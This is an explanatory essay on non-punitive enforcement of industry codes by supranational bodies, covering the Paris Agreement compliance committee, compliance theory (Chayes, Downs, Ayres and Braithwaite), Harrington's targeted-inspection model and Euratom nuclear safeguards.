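# Non-punitive enforcement of industry codes by supranational authorities

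## What an industry code is and who can enforce it

An industry code is a written set of standards for the conduct of firms in one industry. Codes cover matters as different as handling nuclear material and removing hate speech from social networks. National regulators enforce many of them and can usually fine a firm or take away its licence. A supranational authority, meaning a body above the state that can address firms directly, sometimes has far weaker powers. It may be able to question firms, send inspectors, issue warnings and publish its findings, but not impose fines.

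Following the code costs the firms money, and they know that the authority has little or no power to make breaking it cost more. Such limits are not new. Under the Euratom treaty, in force since 1958, the European Commission can inspect and warn nuclear operators but cannot fine them.

A supranational authority's enforcement options depend on the type of code and on whether the authority has power over firms themselves or only over their governments.

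### Three kinds of code

A free-standing voluntary code has no law of its own behind it. The EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, which large online platforms signed, began as one. The Commission could do little more than ask the signatories for reports and comment on them in public. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of EU codes from early 2025, recounts that critics at the time complained about the code's lack of enforcement mechanisms. Other laws can still apply to a signatory that breaks its commitments. EU consumer law, for instance, treats it as misleading for a trader to advertise that it follows a code and then break a firm commitment in it.

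Some codes serve as evidence of compliance with a law. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, a firm can cite its adherence to an approved code of conduct to help show that it meets its legal duties. Those duties come from the regulation and apply equally to firms that never joined the code, which have to show compliance some other way. Departing from the code is therefore not in itself an offence, but the firm loses a convenient piece of evidence, and the authority may ask whether it has also broken the law. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products) is another code of this kind.

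Finally, a public authority can make a code binding on a whole industry. Under a long-established procedure in German labour law, the state can declare a collective agreement generally valid. The agreement then covers employers in the sector who had no part in it, which is meant to stop them from undercutting those who did. Both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act let the Commission grant a code "general validity", but the AI Act doesn't define the phrase. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* argues for reading it in the German sense, but concedes that it is also defensible to read the phrase more narrowly, as concerning only the territory where the code is valid.

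These differences matter to a firm deciding whether to sign. Signing gives the authority a list of promises to check, so a firm may stay out because it expects inspectors to start with the companies that signed. The same analysis treats this as a real weakness of codes that firms can decline. Also, if the authority enforces promises that go beyond the law as strictly as legal duties, a sensible company will stop making them. The analysis proposes remedies that include a "safe harbor", which would protect firms from punishment if they tried in good faith to keep their extra commitments. Mild enforcement also gives a company less reason to regret setting a voluntary target, since it risks only a warning for missing it, but a warning may not be enough to make the company meet the target.

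### Authorities that reach firms and bodies that reach states

Most international organisations are intergovernmental bodies. Their rules bind states, and each state must then regulate its own firms. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) uses "implementation" to mean putting an international commitment into practice, which includes passing domestic legislation, writing regulations, setting up institutions and enforcing the rules. An international standard therefore reaches a company only after the state accepts the commitment, its parliament turns it into law and a national agency applies that law to the firm. The government then reports back to the international body.

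Any of these stages can fail. The parliament may never pass the law, or the agency may have no staff who understand the industry. The government may own the firm, or depend on it for exports, and prefer not to look closely. The intergovernmental body can then complain only to the government, which may be the cause of the failure. A supranational authority can skip most of these stages by writing directly to the company, which has to answer.

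Supranational and intergovernmental bodies differ more in whom they can legally address than in whom they inspect. Inspectors from the European Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, may visit the same nuclear fuel plant in the EU and count the same drums of uranium. If the count is wrong because the operator kept bad records, the Commission can warn the operator by name. The IAEA's conclusions concern the state's obligations, and it has no authority to discipline the company.

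So the body's constitution determines who can be inspected or warned in their own right, and whose reputation suffers when the findings come out. It also affects what the body is likely to know, because an authority with its own right to ask a firm for documents does not have to rely on a government's summary of them. But a supranational authority seldom has police, so if a firm refuses entry, the authority will normally need a court order and help from the state where the premises are.

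### The measures, from mild to severe

An authority that suspects a breach can use a fairly standard set of measures, which the table lists in the usual order of severity. A measure counts as non-punitive if it is meant to restore compliance, and as punitive if it is meant to impose a loss for past conduct.

| Measure | What the authority does | Non-punitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Asks the firm for documents or data | Yes |
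| Inspection | Examines the firm's sites, records or systems | Yes |
| Warning | Tells the firm that it is in breach, or close to it | Yes |
| Corrective order | Binds the firm to put a stated fault right by a stated date | Yes |
| Publication | Makes the breach and the firm's name public | Depends on the purpose |
| Loss of market access | Stops the firm from selling a product or service | Yes, if it ends when the firm cures the fault |
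| Periodic penalty | Charges the firm for each day or week of non-compliance, until it complies | In purpose, yes, though it takes money |
| Fine | Charges the firm a sum for what it has already done | No |

The order is a convention and does not necessarily reflect how severely each measure affects a company. A company would often much rather pay a fine than withdraw its main product for six months, and a firm that depends on its reputation may fear a press release more than either.

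Publication is the hardest measure to classify as punitive or non-punitive. An authority may publish its findings to help customers protect themselves or to humiliate the firm, but the harm to the firm looks the same in either case. Periodic penalties are also hard to classify. They are formally forward-looking, because the payments stop when the firm complies. But the firm still loses money because of a breach, so it is more natural to group them with fines than with warnings.

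This account of enforcement without punishment includes fines because a fine is the usual backstop, the stronger power that applies if milder measures fail. Suppose that a regulator with the power to fine sends a hundred warnings and ninety firms correct the fault. That number doesn't show how many firms responded to the warning itself and how many to the possibility of a fine. Finding out what warnings achieve alone requires comparing bodies that can only warn with bodies that can also fine. Another body, such as a national regulator or a court, may hold the backstop, and the firm will take that into account.

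### What "non-punitive" means in the Paris Agreement

The clearest legal use of the term comes from climate law, where the regulated parties are states. Article 15 of the 2015 Paris Agreement set up a committee to help countries carry out the agreement and to promote compliance with it. According to UNFCCC, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, the committee must be facilitative, work in a way that is "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive", and pay particular attention to each country's capabilities and circumstances. The committee's working rules, UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*, open with the same wording.

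"Non-punitive" means that the state loses no money or rights at the end of a case, and "non-adversarial" means that the case is run as a conversation about obstacles, with no accuser or defendant. The agreement's predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, was more punitive, since its compliance committee had an enforcement branch that could suspend a state from emissions trading.

The Paris committee has twelve members. According to UNFCCC's *Composition and meetings of the Committee*, two come from each of the UN's five regional groups, one from the small island states and one from the least developed countries. The committee can open a case without anyone's permission if a country has failed to submit or maintain a national climate plan, failed to send in mandatory reports, or skipped the sessions at which countries question one another about progress. It can also do so if a developed country has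 failed to submit its regular statement about climate finance. If what a country submits has serious and persistent flaws, the committee can take the matter up only with that country's consent.

Once a case is open, the committee writes letters, sends reminders, holds consultations and puts governments in touch with bodies that offer money or expertise. It can bring problems that many countries share to the annual conference of the parties. It cannot extend a deadline. *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner*, an August 2026 report in the Swedish magazine *Miljö & Utveckling*, states that the committee also cannot punish a government.

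Few countries submitted their new climate plans by the deadline of 10 February 2025. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), 171 of the 195 parties had still submitted nothing when the committee met that April, and six others had submitted late. Thirty-seven countries had missed at least one mandatory item in the reports on emissions and progress due at the end of 2024. The committee opened a case on each of these failures, 208 in all (some countries had two). It excused countries that had filed late but before the meeting.

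By early October 2025 the number without a new plan had fallen to 130. Dozens of governments had written back, citing shortages of money and data, slow approval procedures, changes of government and, in some cases, war. Four had a consultation with the committee, by video because it had no funds to meet them in person. More than 45 countries had not replied.

The number of countries without a new plan then fell quickly. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) reports 55 in March 2026 and 45 in July, when there were 194 parties. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the climate conference that November, reports 167 plans, which leaves 27 missing.

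The committee's letters may have helped bring in the missing climate plans, but the counts alone cannot show how much. The committee wrote to every country whose plan was still missing in April, so there is no group of late countries without a letter to compare them with. The largest increase, 75 plans between October and March, also spans the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, and governments have their own reasons for wanting a plan ready before a climate conference. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), a summary of the committee's year, describes the plans that had arrived by March as results of the committee's work, which goes further than this evidence supports.

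In July 2026 the Paris committee found that all 194 parties had "maintained" a climate plan, but the test was only whether the public registry held a plan whose time frame covered the date of the meeting, so an old plan could pass. Raustiala warns against reading much into results like this. Compliance means only that behaviour matches a rule, and it can be high even when the rule's effectiveness, meaning how much it changed behaviour, is close to nil. In his example, the whaling treaties for most of their history set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance looked nearly perfect. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so actual compliance was lower than it appeared. The Paris committee's record is mostly about the filing of documents, which asks little of governments, so it is weak evidence of whether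 a body of this type could secure compliance with more demanding obligations.

By July 2026, twelve countries had an overdue plan or report and had not responded to any of the committee's notifications, despite several reminders. The committee must be non-punitive, and its members could not agree on whether even to name the twelve. They postponed the decision in March. In July they postponed it again, until September, and invited the twelve to a consultation.

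The committee eventually named three countries. UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, relaying a report by Climate Home News, lists them as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea. By the time of the committee's 2026 annual report, they were the only countries that had submitted neither a climate plan nor a progress report and had also not answered any messages. The fall from twelve to three is consistent with the prospect of publicity prompting some governments to respond, though the invitation to a consultation and the approach of another climate conference, which came in the same weeks, may also have contributed. The committee said it published the names to encourage engagement, and it invited the three governments to a meeting in early 2027 to discuss their difficulties.

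## Why firms and states comply when no one punishes them

A company thinking of breaking an industry code can weigh what it would gain against what it might lose. Let g be the gain from the violation (the price of a skipped safety test, say), p the chance that someone discovers it, and F the fine. Discovery may also cost the firm customers, cheap insurance or the goodwill of its regulators, and R stands for all of these other losses together. If the firm keeps its gain even after discovery, the violation brings in g and costs p(F + R) on average. A firm that looks only at the money therefore complies when

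g ≤ p(F + R).

Suppose a violation would save the firm €10 million, the chance of discovery is one in two, and discovery would cost the firm €8 million in lost business. Without a fine, the expected loss is only €4 million, so the firm gains by cheating. For the firm to comply, the fine and the lost business must total at least €20 million, so the fine must be at least €12 million.

If an authority cannot fine, F = 0 and R is the only loss a firm faces when it is discovered. More inspections would not deter the firm in this example, because even if discovery were certain, it would lose €8 million, which is less than it gains. If the rate of discovery stayed the same, R would have to rise to €20 million to deter it.

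Whether a firm complies depends heavily on whether it can keep what it gains by cheating. If the authority discovers a skipped test in time to make the firm run it, the firm saves €10 million only when it isn't caught, which is half the time. The saving is then worth €5 million on average, and a fine of €2 million is enough to deter the violation. Even without a fine, the firm's expected loss is €4 million, so it gains only €1 million by cheating, and raising the chance of discovery to 56 percent removes that gain. A corrective order can therefore partly replace a fine, but only if it comes early, because a firm that has already sold an untested product for two years has made most of its gain.

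For states, much of R is reputation. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, reviews the research and finds that theories based on self-interest rely mainly on this mechanism. In these theories, a government that breaks an agreement for a quick gain expects to lose more later, when others hesitate to deal with it. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts lost reputation as a punishment, along with a withheld loan or a stalled negotiation on another subject. By his definition, an authority that relies on publicity still relies on punishment, but customers, investors or other firms in the industry carry it out. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on pressure from other firms.

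Some firms would comply even if R were zero. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) mentions firms that meet a standard in the hope that the regulator will raise it for the whole industry, which would hurt their rivals more than them. It also mentions people who dislike breaking rules. In both cases g is smaller than an accountant would calculate, and may be negative.

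### Non-compliance as a management problem

The managerial school holds that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, whereas the formula treats every violation as a decision. The school sees help, reporting and discussion as the best cure. Its best-known members are the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who wrote about states and treaties. In *On compliance* (1993), they argue that nobody can measure how well states keep their agreements in general. They regard it as a working assumption that states usually comply, and equally as a working assumption that states comply only when it suits them. They defend the first as plausible and useful. They ask for a level of compliance that is "acceptable" given the interests at stake rather than perfect.

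*The New Sovereignty* (1995) attributes non-compliance with treaties to three causes. The language of a treaty may be ambiguous, so that two governments read it differently in good faith. A government may lack the money, staff or control over its own agencies and companies that it needs to keep its promise. Economies and governments may also change in the years between making a promise and carrying it out.

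Punishment does little to solve any of these problems. A fine does not make an unclear rule clearer, and it takes money from a party that may already have too little. Chayes and Chayes also think that sanctions rarely work. Few treaties provide for them, and parties seldom use them even when a treaty does. Sanctions are expensive for the country that imposes them and usually need a great power to take the lead, so countries apply them unevenly, which makes them look illegitimate. If a country retaliates against overfishing by overfishing itself, it hurts every state that kept to its quota and may not hurt the culprit enough to change its behaviour.

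The remedies for noncompliance address its causes. Dispute settlement, which need not involve a court, clarifies what the rule means. Technical and financial assistance helps parties that lack the capacity to comply. Transparency lets each party see that the others are complying, and exposes any party that isn't to pressure from the rest.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that transparency deters deliberate cheating by making discovery likely, whether or not sanctions follow. Under the formula, raising p helps if discovery takes away the firm's gain or brings some loss R. If the firm keeps its gain and nobody reacts, p is multiplied by zero, so raising it has no effect. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make much the same objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, writing that the importance of transparency almost always lies in the reaction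 it provokes.

Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that both schools need information about violations, since an authority can neither help nor punish a party whose violation it hasn't noticed. Victims are often the cheapest monitors. An exporter soon notices an illegal tariff and complains to its government, so the trade regime can do without inspectors. An authority can't rely on victims for information when they cannot detect the violation or their government has no interest in protecting them. Dai therefore warns against copying the inspection systems of arms control treaties into fields where governments have different incentives.

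Much of the managerial diagnosis also applies to companies. A code that asks for "appropriate" testing leaves room for honest disagreement, and a small firm may employ nobody who can run the tests. The diagnosis fits a large company with a big legal department less well. Downs doubts that it always fits states, because both ambiguity and incapacity can be deliberate. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they could not agree on a clear one, and a government can later use the vagueness as an excuse. If the ambiguity were innocent, he argues, the parties would be eager to clear it up once a problem appeared. Capacity is partly a choice too, since politicians and business executives often find more resources for oversight after a scandal. And if the usual response to non-compliance is money and advice, other parties may conclude that non-compliance isn't urgent.

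### Depth of cooperation

A more serious objection concerns the evidence. Downs and his two co-authors belong to the enforcement school, which holds that demanding agreements survive only if the parties lose by violating them. They accept that states mostly comply with their treaties and that sanctions are rare, but they reject the inference that sanctions are unnecessary.

They explain the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But an orchestra that hardly rehearses can avoid embarrassment by playing easier music. Until she allows for the difficulty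 of the pieces, she can't tell from her count what effect the cuts had.

States also choose which treaties to make. They rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break, so existing treaties are disproportionately ones that states find easy to keep. Compliance rates therefore leave out what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at the time of signing, or the trend up to then, as a rough substitute. The whaling quotas that Raustiala described were very shallow by this measure. Chayes and Chayes mention the same quotas but still regard compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness.

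A simple model of trade policy shows why a treaty's depth should matter. Two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff when they do not cooperate, and consider a treaty that cuts both tariffs by the same proportion. Each would benefit from the treaty, but would do better in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other country cuts. The only deterrent is that the other country will respond to a violation by suspending the treaty for some number of periods. Deeper cuts increase the gain from cheating faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty.

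Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 in their model, so a benefit next period is worth 95 percent of the same benefit now. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent then needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and deeper cuts need longer punishments. At this discount factor, all of a treaty's future benefits together are worth only 19 times one period's benefit today (0.95 divided by 0.05). If the cuts are deep enough, a country gains more than that by cheating for a single period, and even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot support the treaty. In their example, this happens when the cut exceeds 37.19 percent.

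The cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as they would gain by cheating. That amount may be more or less than the harm to the other side, so the punishment does not have to fit the offence in any moral sense.

All this is about states, and applying it to firms is an inference. The two countries in the model are equals, and each can punish the other by taking back its own concession. A supranational authority has no tariff to raise against a company. Rival firms might punish a violator if each keeps to the code only as long as the others do, but they would then be undoing the code in order to defend it. The link between depth and temptation does carry over. A more demanding code raises g, so p(F + R) has to rise with it. With no fine, a discovery rate of one half and other losses of €8 million, the firm in the earlier example will accept duties that cost it up to €4 million.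 If the authority cannot raise p or R, that is the limit on how demanding its code can be. A code that the firms helped to write may well stay below this limit and therefore have excellent compliance.

### Evidence on depth and enforcement

One case that Downs and colleagues discuss involves companies. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 the regime began requiring tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that they no longer needed to fill their oil tanks with seawater and pump it out again. The new tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, yet compliance was almost perfect. Managerialists had cited the case as support for their view, but Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now turn away or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. One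 day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

The tanker rules changed p as well as R. An inspector can see a ballast tank in port, but usually no one sees a discharge at night in mid-ocean, so the case does not show how much of the improvement came from detention alone. The result is still encouraging for an authority that cannot impose fines. Detention ends when the owner puts the ship's papers in order, so it is non-punitive in the same sense as a temporary loss of market access. The enforcement school would still call it a punishment, since the owner probably loses money while the ship is detained.

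Downs and two colleagues studied fifty multilateral environmental agreements. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified a sanction, a fine or another means of enforcement. The researchers scored each agreement for the strength of its enforcement and for its depth, and found a high correlation of 0.74 between the scores. But Downs acknowledges that the measure of depth was crude. It compared behaviour at signing with behaviour some years later, so it also picked up changes that had nothing to do with the treaty. Even a perfect measure would not show whether enforcement made deep agreements work or whether governments insisted on enforcement when the stakes were high.

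Downs also explains why the rarity of sanctions proves little for either side. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so punishments are rare both when deterrence succeeds and when it is unnecessary. Private settlements are just as hard to interpret, because the parties may have settled only to avoid a formal case, as defendants do in plea bargaining.

Some cases are awkward for the enforcement school too. Around the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their arsenals without provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, since the cuts are measured against the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. They also call the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification and polluters were ready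 to make them anyway. Either reply may be right. But if every success without enforcement turns out to have been shallow, the theory becomes very hard to test.

Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. These changes lower g in the formula. When a cleaner process becomes cheaper than the dirty one, nobody needs to police the switch. But governments know much less about how to bring about such changes than about how to threaten a penalty, and regulators usually can't wait for prices to fall.

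### Combining help with the threat of sanctions

The two schools give opposite advice, but an authority can follow both. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) argues that the European Union does this with its member states, and that each method makes the other more effective.

The EU uses an escalation ladder, a fixed order of measures from mild to severe, and moves up only while non-compliance continues. At the bottom, the Commission pays for adjustment in poorer regions, gives new members extra time and issues guidance on unclear rules. If it suspects a violation, it first talks to the government informally, which clears up misunderstandings. It then sends a letter of formal notice, followed by a "reasoned opinion" that sets out the legal case, and finally takes the state to the Court of Justice. Since 1993 the Court has been able to penalize a state that ignores its judgment.

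Most of the European Commission's cases against member states end before they reach the European Court of Justice. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to the twelve states that Tallberg counts, but only 5,900 reasoned opinions. It referred 1,737 cases to the Court, equal to 11 percent of the number of notices. From 1997 to 2000 it proposed daily penalties of €6,000 to €264,000 in 21 cases. Only Greece had to pay, over a waste dump in Crete.

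Tallberg plausibly reads these figures as the joint effect of management and enforcement, but they do not separate the two. A case can close because the state complied, because the Commission was wrong, or because the two sides compromised. The Commission did not propose its first penalty until January 1997, so for most of the period the worst that a stubborn government faced from the Commission and the Court was another public defeat (from the early 1990s its own citizens could also sue it for damages). Tallberg's totals do not show whether cases dropped away at a similar rate in those earlier years. If they did, the prospect of losing in court was already securing a good deal of compliance without the threat of a fine.

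Other work on the EU suggests that incentives and capacity, the factors the two theories stress, don't fully explain compliance. *Law and Order in the European Union*, an analysis of violations from 1978 to 2002, finds that neither theory explains why some member states break EU law more often than others, and points to how much freedom each government has from its own parliament. Sedelmeier (2009) finds the record of the countries that joined in 2004 puzzling, because both theories gave reasons to expect serious trouble. These countries had no part in making the rules, so adjusting to them should have been hard, and their administrations were supposed to be weak. These findings don't contradict Tallberg's main claim, which is about how the EU ends violations once it has found them.

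The best-known version of the combined approach was written for national regulators and companies. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should start with persuasion and become tougher only if the firm does not respond. They drew the measures as a pyramid. Persuasion is the broad base because the regulator uses it most. Above it come warning letters, civil and criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the narrow top, permanent loss of the licence. When the firm starts to cooperate again, the regulator returns to milder measures.

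They reason that firms, and the people within them, have mixed motives. A regulator that begins with punishment wastes money on firms that would have complied if asked, and may turn them into opponents. But cynical firms will take advantage of a regulator that can only persuade. With a severe sanction in the background, the regulator can be friendly, because managers know roughly what will follow if they ignore a polite letter. In the formula, F now grows each time the firm refuses, instead of being a single number.

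Critics of the pyramid have found several weak points:

- **Contact may be too rare.** Responding to a firm's behaviour takes repeated meetings, and many regulators see a given site once in several years. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to bring in outsiders. They wanted public interest groups to have the regulator's information and a seat at the table, so that someone else would be watching the firm and the regulator alike.
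- **The first violation may be the one that matters.** Starting with a friendly talk makes little sense if a single breach can blow up a plant. The usual reply is that the order is a presumption, and that a regulator should start higher up when the danger is great enough.
- **Threats can spoil persuasion.** A manager who thought of safety as a duty may start to treat it as a negotiation once the inspector mentions penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the threat to stay in the background for this reason, though a threat that nobody mentions may also be one that nobody believes.
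- **Similar breaches get different treatment.** A polite firm gets advice and a rude one gets a fine for the same fault. Defenders reply that the aim is to have the fault repaired, so a firm's willingness to repair it is a proper thing to take into account. That is a reasonable answer for corrective orders, and a weaker one for criminal penalties.
- **The top may be unusable.** A regulator that can choose only between a letter and closing the company will often send another letter. The intermediate steps are there to solve this problem, because each has to be just severe enough for the regulator to be willing to use it.

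An authority that cannot impose fines does not have the top of the pyramid. Braithwaite later considered a similar problem in poor countries, where regulators often lack the means to punish large firms. He suggested that a weak regulator can escalate by recruiting others, such as foreign regulators, campaigners or business partners, until the pressure is sufficient. A supranational authority could do the same where another body has the power to punish, but it would then depend on that body's willingness to act.

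### How small fines can go further

A regulator with weak penalties can also concentrate them. The economist Winston Harrington showed how in 1988, in response to a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency. *Regulatory dealing* summarizes the puzzle: the agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, and firms still complied much of the time.

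In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups. It inspects the first lightly and the second closely, and it sets higher fines for the second. If it catches a firm in the first group violating the rules, it moves the firm to the second. The firm can return only after it passes an inspection, and even then only with a certain probability.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model with a compliance cost of 200 per round. In the lightly inspected group, the chance of inspection was 0.2 and the fine was 50, so violating cost a firm 10 on average. In the closely inspected group, the chance was 0.5 and the fine was 300, so violating cost 150 on average. A firm that considered only the current round would violate in both groups, because complying cost more than the average fine.

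A firm that looks ahead may act differently. Suppose each round has a nine in ten chance of being followed by another, so a firm expects ten rounds. The table shows the total expected cost to a firm that starts in the closely inspected group, calculated from the model's formulas. Release is the chance that a firm returns to the lightly inspected group after passing an inspection.

| Firm's strategy | Cost if release is 0.9 | Cost if release is 0.1 |
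|---|---|---|
| Comply until released, then violate | 877 | 1,737 |
| Always violate | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When a firm has a good chance of release, it complies in order to get out, even though compliance costs more than the expected fine in every round. The fine of 300 induces compliance even though the firm never pays it. When the chance of release is poor, compliance isn't worthwhile and the firm keeps violating, so a regulator that never forgives loses this effect.

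The transfer rule increases compliance, but only to a limited extent. A firm that follows the best strategy violates as soon as it returns to the lightly inspected group, which holds the firms with good records. Over a long period it spends about 69 percent of its time in that group, so it complies in roughly three rounds out of ten. Without the transfer rule, it would never comply.

Cason and Gangadharan ran the game with 114 students, who paid for compliance and fines out of their earnings. At a compliance cost of 200, the model predicts that everyone in the closely inspected group will violate when the chance of release is 0.1 and that nobody will when it is 0.9. The students' actual violation rates were 49 percent and 37 percent, so violations fell as predicted, but by much less. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gap to ordinary error, since students made the more profitable choice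 more often when the difference in profit was large. A company with a compliance department may or may not calculate better than a student playing for about $13.

Field evidence for Harrington's model is thin. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills in which inspectors came more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation, as the model assumes. They also cite a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites in which inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly. *Regulatory dealing* suggests another explanation of the puzzle, that the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, which would produce the same mix of lenience and compliance.

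*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that the scheme needs fewer inspections if the regulator moves firms into the closely inspected group at random and releases them only when an inspection finds them in compliance. This is less fair, because a firm can be placed in that group without having done anything wrong.

None of these schemes works if violators face no fine or other consequence when they are caught, because a violator in the closely inspected group then suffers only the nuisance of the inspections. An authority that cannot fine would have to make being in that group unpleasant in some other way, most obviously by publicity. If it published violations only for firms in that group, and each publication cost a firm 300 in lost business, a firm with a good chance of release from the group would still do best to comply until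 it got out.

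## Inspections, warnings and corrective orders

An authority can make violations less attractive without imposing fines. Inspections raise the chance that it detects a violation, and a corrective order can take away some of what the firm gained. A warning has neither effect directly, but it specifies what the firm should fix and often sets a deadline.

The European Commission's nuclear inspectors apply these measures directly to plant operators. The Euratom treaty requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use, for example by moving civil plutonium into a weapons programme. These checks, known as safeguards, are separate from reactor safety, which is covered by national regulators and the industry's own peer reviews.

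### The enforcement cycle

The cycle starts with the firm's declaration. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires the operator of a new plant to send a full technical description at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The operator must announce changes to the access routes at least 20 days before the work starts, and can report lesser changes up to 30 days after finishing them. The Commission then consults the operator and the government and writes rules for that plant. These rules divide the plant into zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves, and set how often it must count its stock.

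Inspectors plan their work around the firm's own description of its site. If the firm leaves out a storeroom or moves a pipe without telling anyone, inspectors may look in the wrong place and find nothing wrong.

The operator also keeps records, and each month it reports every change in its stock. Suppose a zone held 500 kg of uranium at the last count and has since received 200 kg and shipped 180 kg. It should now hold 520 kg, which is its "book inventory". If the operator counts the stock and finds 517 kg, the other 3 kg are "material unaccounted for". Someone may have stolen them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. Inspectors check whether the gap is larger than measurement error would explain. At a big plant, a tiny percentage error can amount to several kilograms, so someone could steal small amounts over time without being detected. Still, few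 industries give inspectors such a good way to check. Evaluators of an AI model, for instance, have no book figure to compare with their test results.

Poor records make it useless to compare a plant's books with its stock. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) describes an example at Dounreay in Scotland, where the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority ran a plant that recovered uranium from scrap. After a stock count in March 1991, Euratom inspectors told the operator that some transfers of uranium were missing from its records. The operator modified the plant in August, but the unrecorded transfers continued. A count at the end of November showed an unacceptably large gap between the books and the stock, and the operator shut the plant down a few days later.

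Inspectors found tanks whose contents nobody had measured, uranium in the solvent, and material that the November count had missed. The operator washed out the whole plant and counted again. By 3 February 1992 most of the gap had disappeared, and the Commission found no sign that anyone had diverted uranium. But the records were so poor that reaching this conclusion took two months.

Site visits can fail because inspectors don't get in. The Euratom treaty gives them access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If an operator refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for a warrant, and in urgent cases it can issue the order itself. A warrant helps less when the material is hard to reach. Mahony reported in *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* (Irish Times, 2004) that EU inspectors had been unable to access B30, a concrete pond of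 radioactive waste at the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England. They had first visited the site in 1986 and inspected it every year since 1991. By some estimates the pond held 1,300 kg of plutonium, about 400 kg of it in sludge from corroded fuel.

Inspections are also less effective when operators know about them in advance. Under the 2025 regulation, operators send the Commission an outline of the year's activities by 15 November of the previous year, with provisional dates for stock counts, and a detailed programme at least 40 days before each count. Inspectors need these dates because they want to be there when the operator measures the stock. But the operator can then guess when they will come, and can tidy up its paperwork beforehand. Replacing a missing drum of uranium in time is much harder, so prior notice weakens checks on material less than checks on working habits.

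If the inspectors find a fault, the firm gets a chance to answer, and the Commission decides whether to impose a sanction. The Commission gave Dounreay a warning that required two reports. At least two weeks before restarting the plant, the operator had to describe how it would repair the accounting system, and within a month of the restart it had to report how the repaired system was working. If the operator didn't send the second report, or if any of the faults remained, the Commission would consider a further sanction.

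The warning therefore worked much like a corrective order. In it, the Commission also asked for evidence of results. This matters because an authority that closes a case based on a plan alone can easily find the same fault at the next visit. The Commission intended to check the operator's reports against its own verifications. Such checks require inspectors, and an authority short of staff may have to choose between returning to a known offender and visiting a plant it hasn't seen for years.

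### How much inspection is enough

The condition g ≤ p(F + R) applies to a firm that keeps its gain even after discovery. If discovery removes the gain, a firm that cheats gains g only when it escapes, which has probability 1 − p, and otherwise loses F + R. Cheating then doesn't pay if

(1 − p)g ≤ p(F + R),

which is the same as

p ≥ g/(g + F + R).

For the firm in the earlier example, which stood to gain €10 million and lose €8 million, this gives p = 10/18, or about 56 percent. If the firm would lose only the gain if caught, p must be 100 percent. At any lower chance of inspection, the firm might profit from cheating and would at worst end up where it would have been if it had complied.

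The table gives the chance of discovery that deters a firm with a gain of €10 million.

| Fine plus other losses (F + R) | Firm keeps the gain | Firm loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | No chance is high enough | 100% |
| €8 million | No chance is high enough | 56% |
| €10 million | 100% | 50% |
| €40 million | 25% | 20% |
| €90 million | 11% | 10% |

Removing the firm's gain from a violation adds little deterrence when the firm already stands to lose €90 million. But if it stands to lose only €8 million, no amount of inspection can deter it unless the authority can also remove the gain. The power to stop or reverse a violation is therefore most valuable to the authorities with the weakest penalties.

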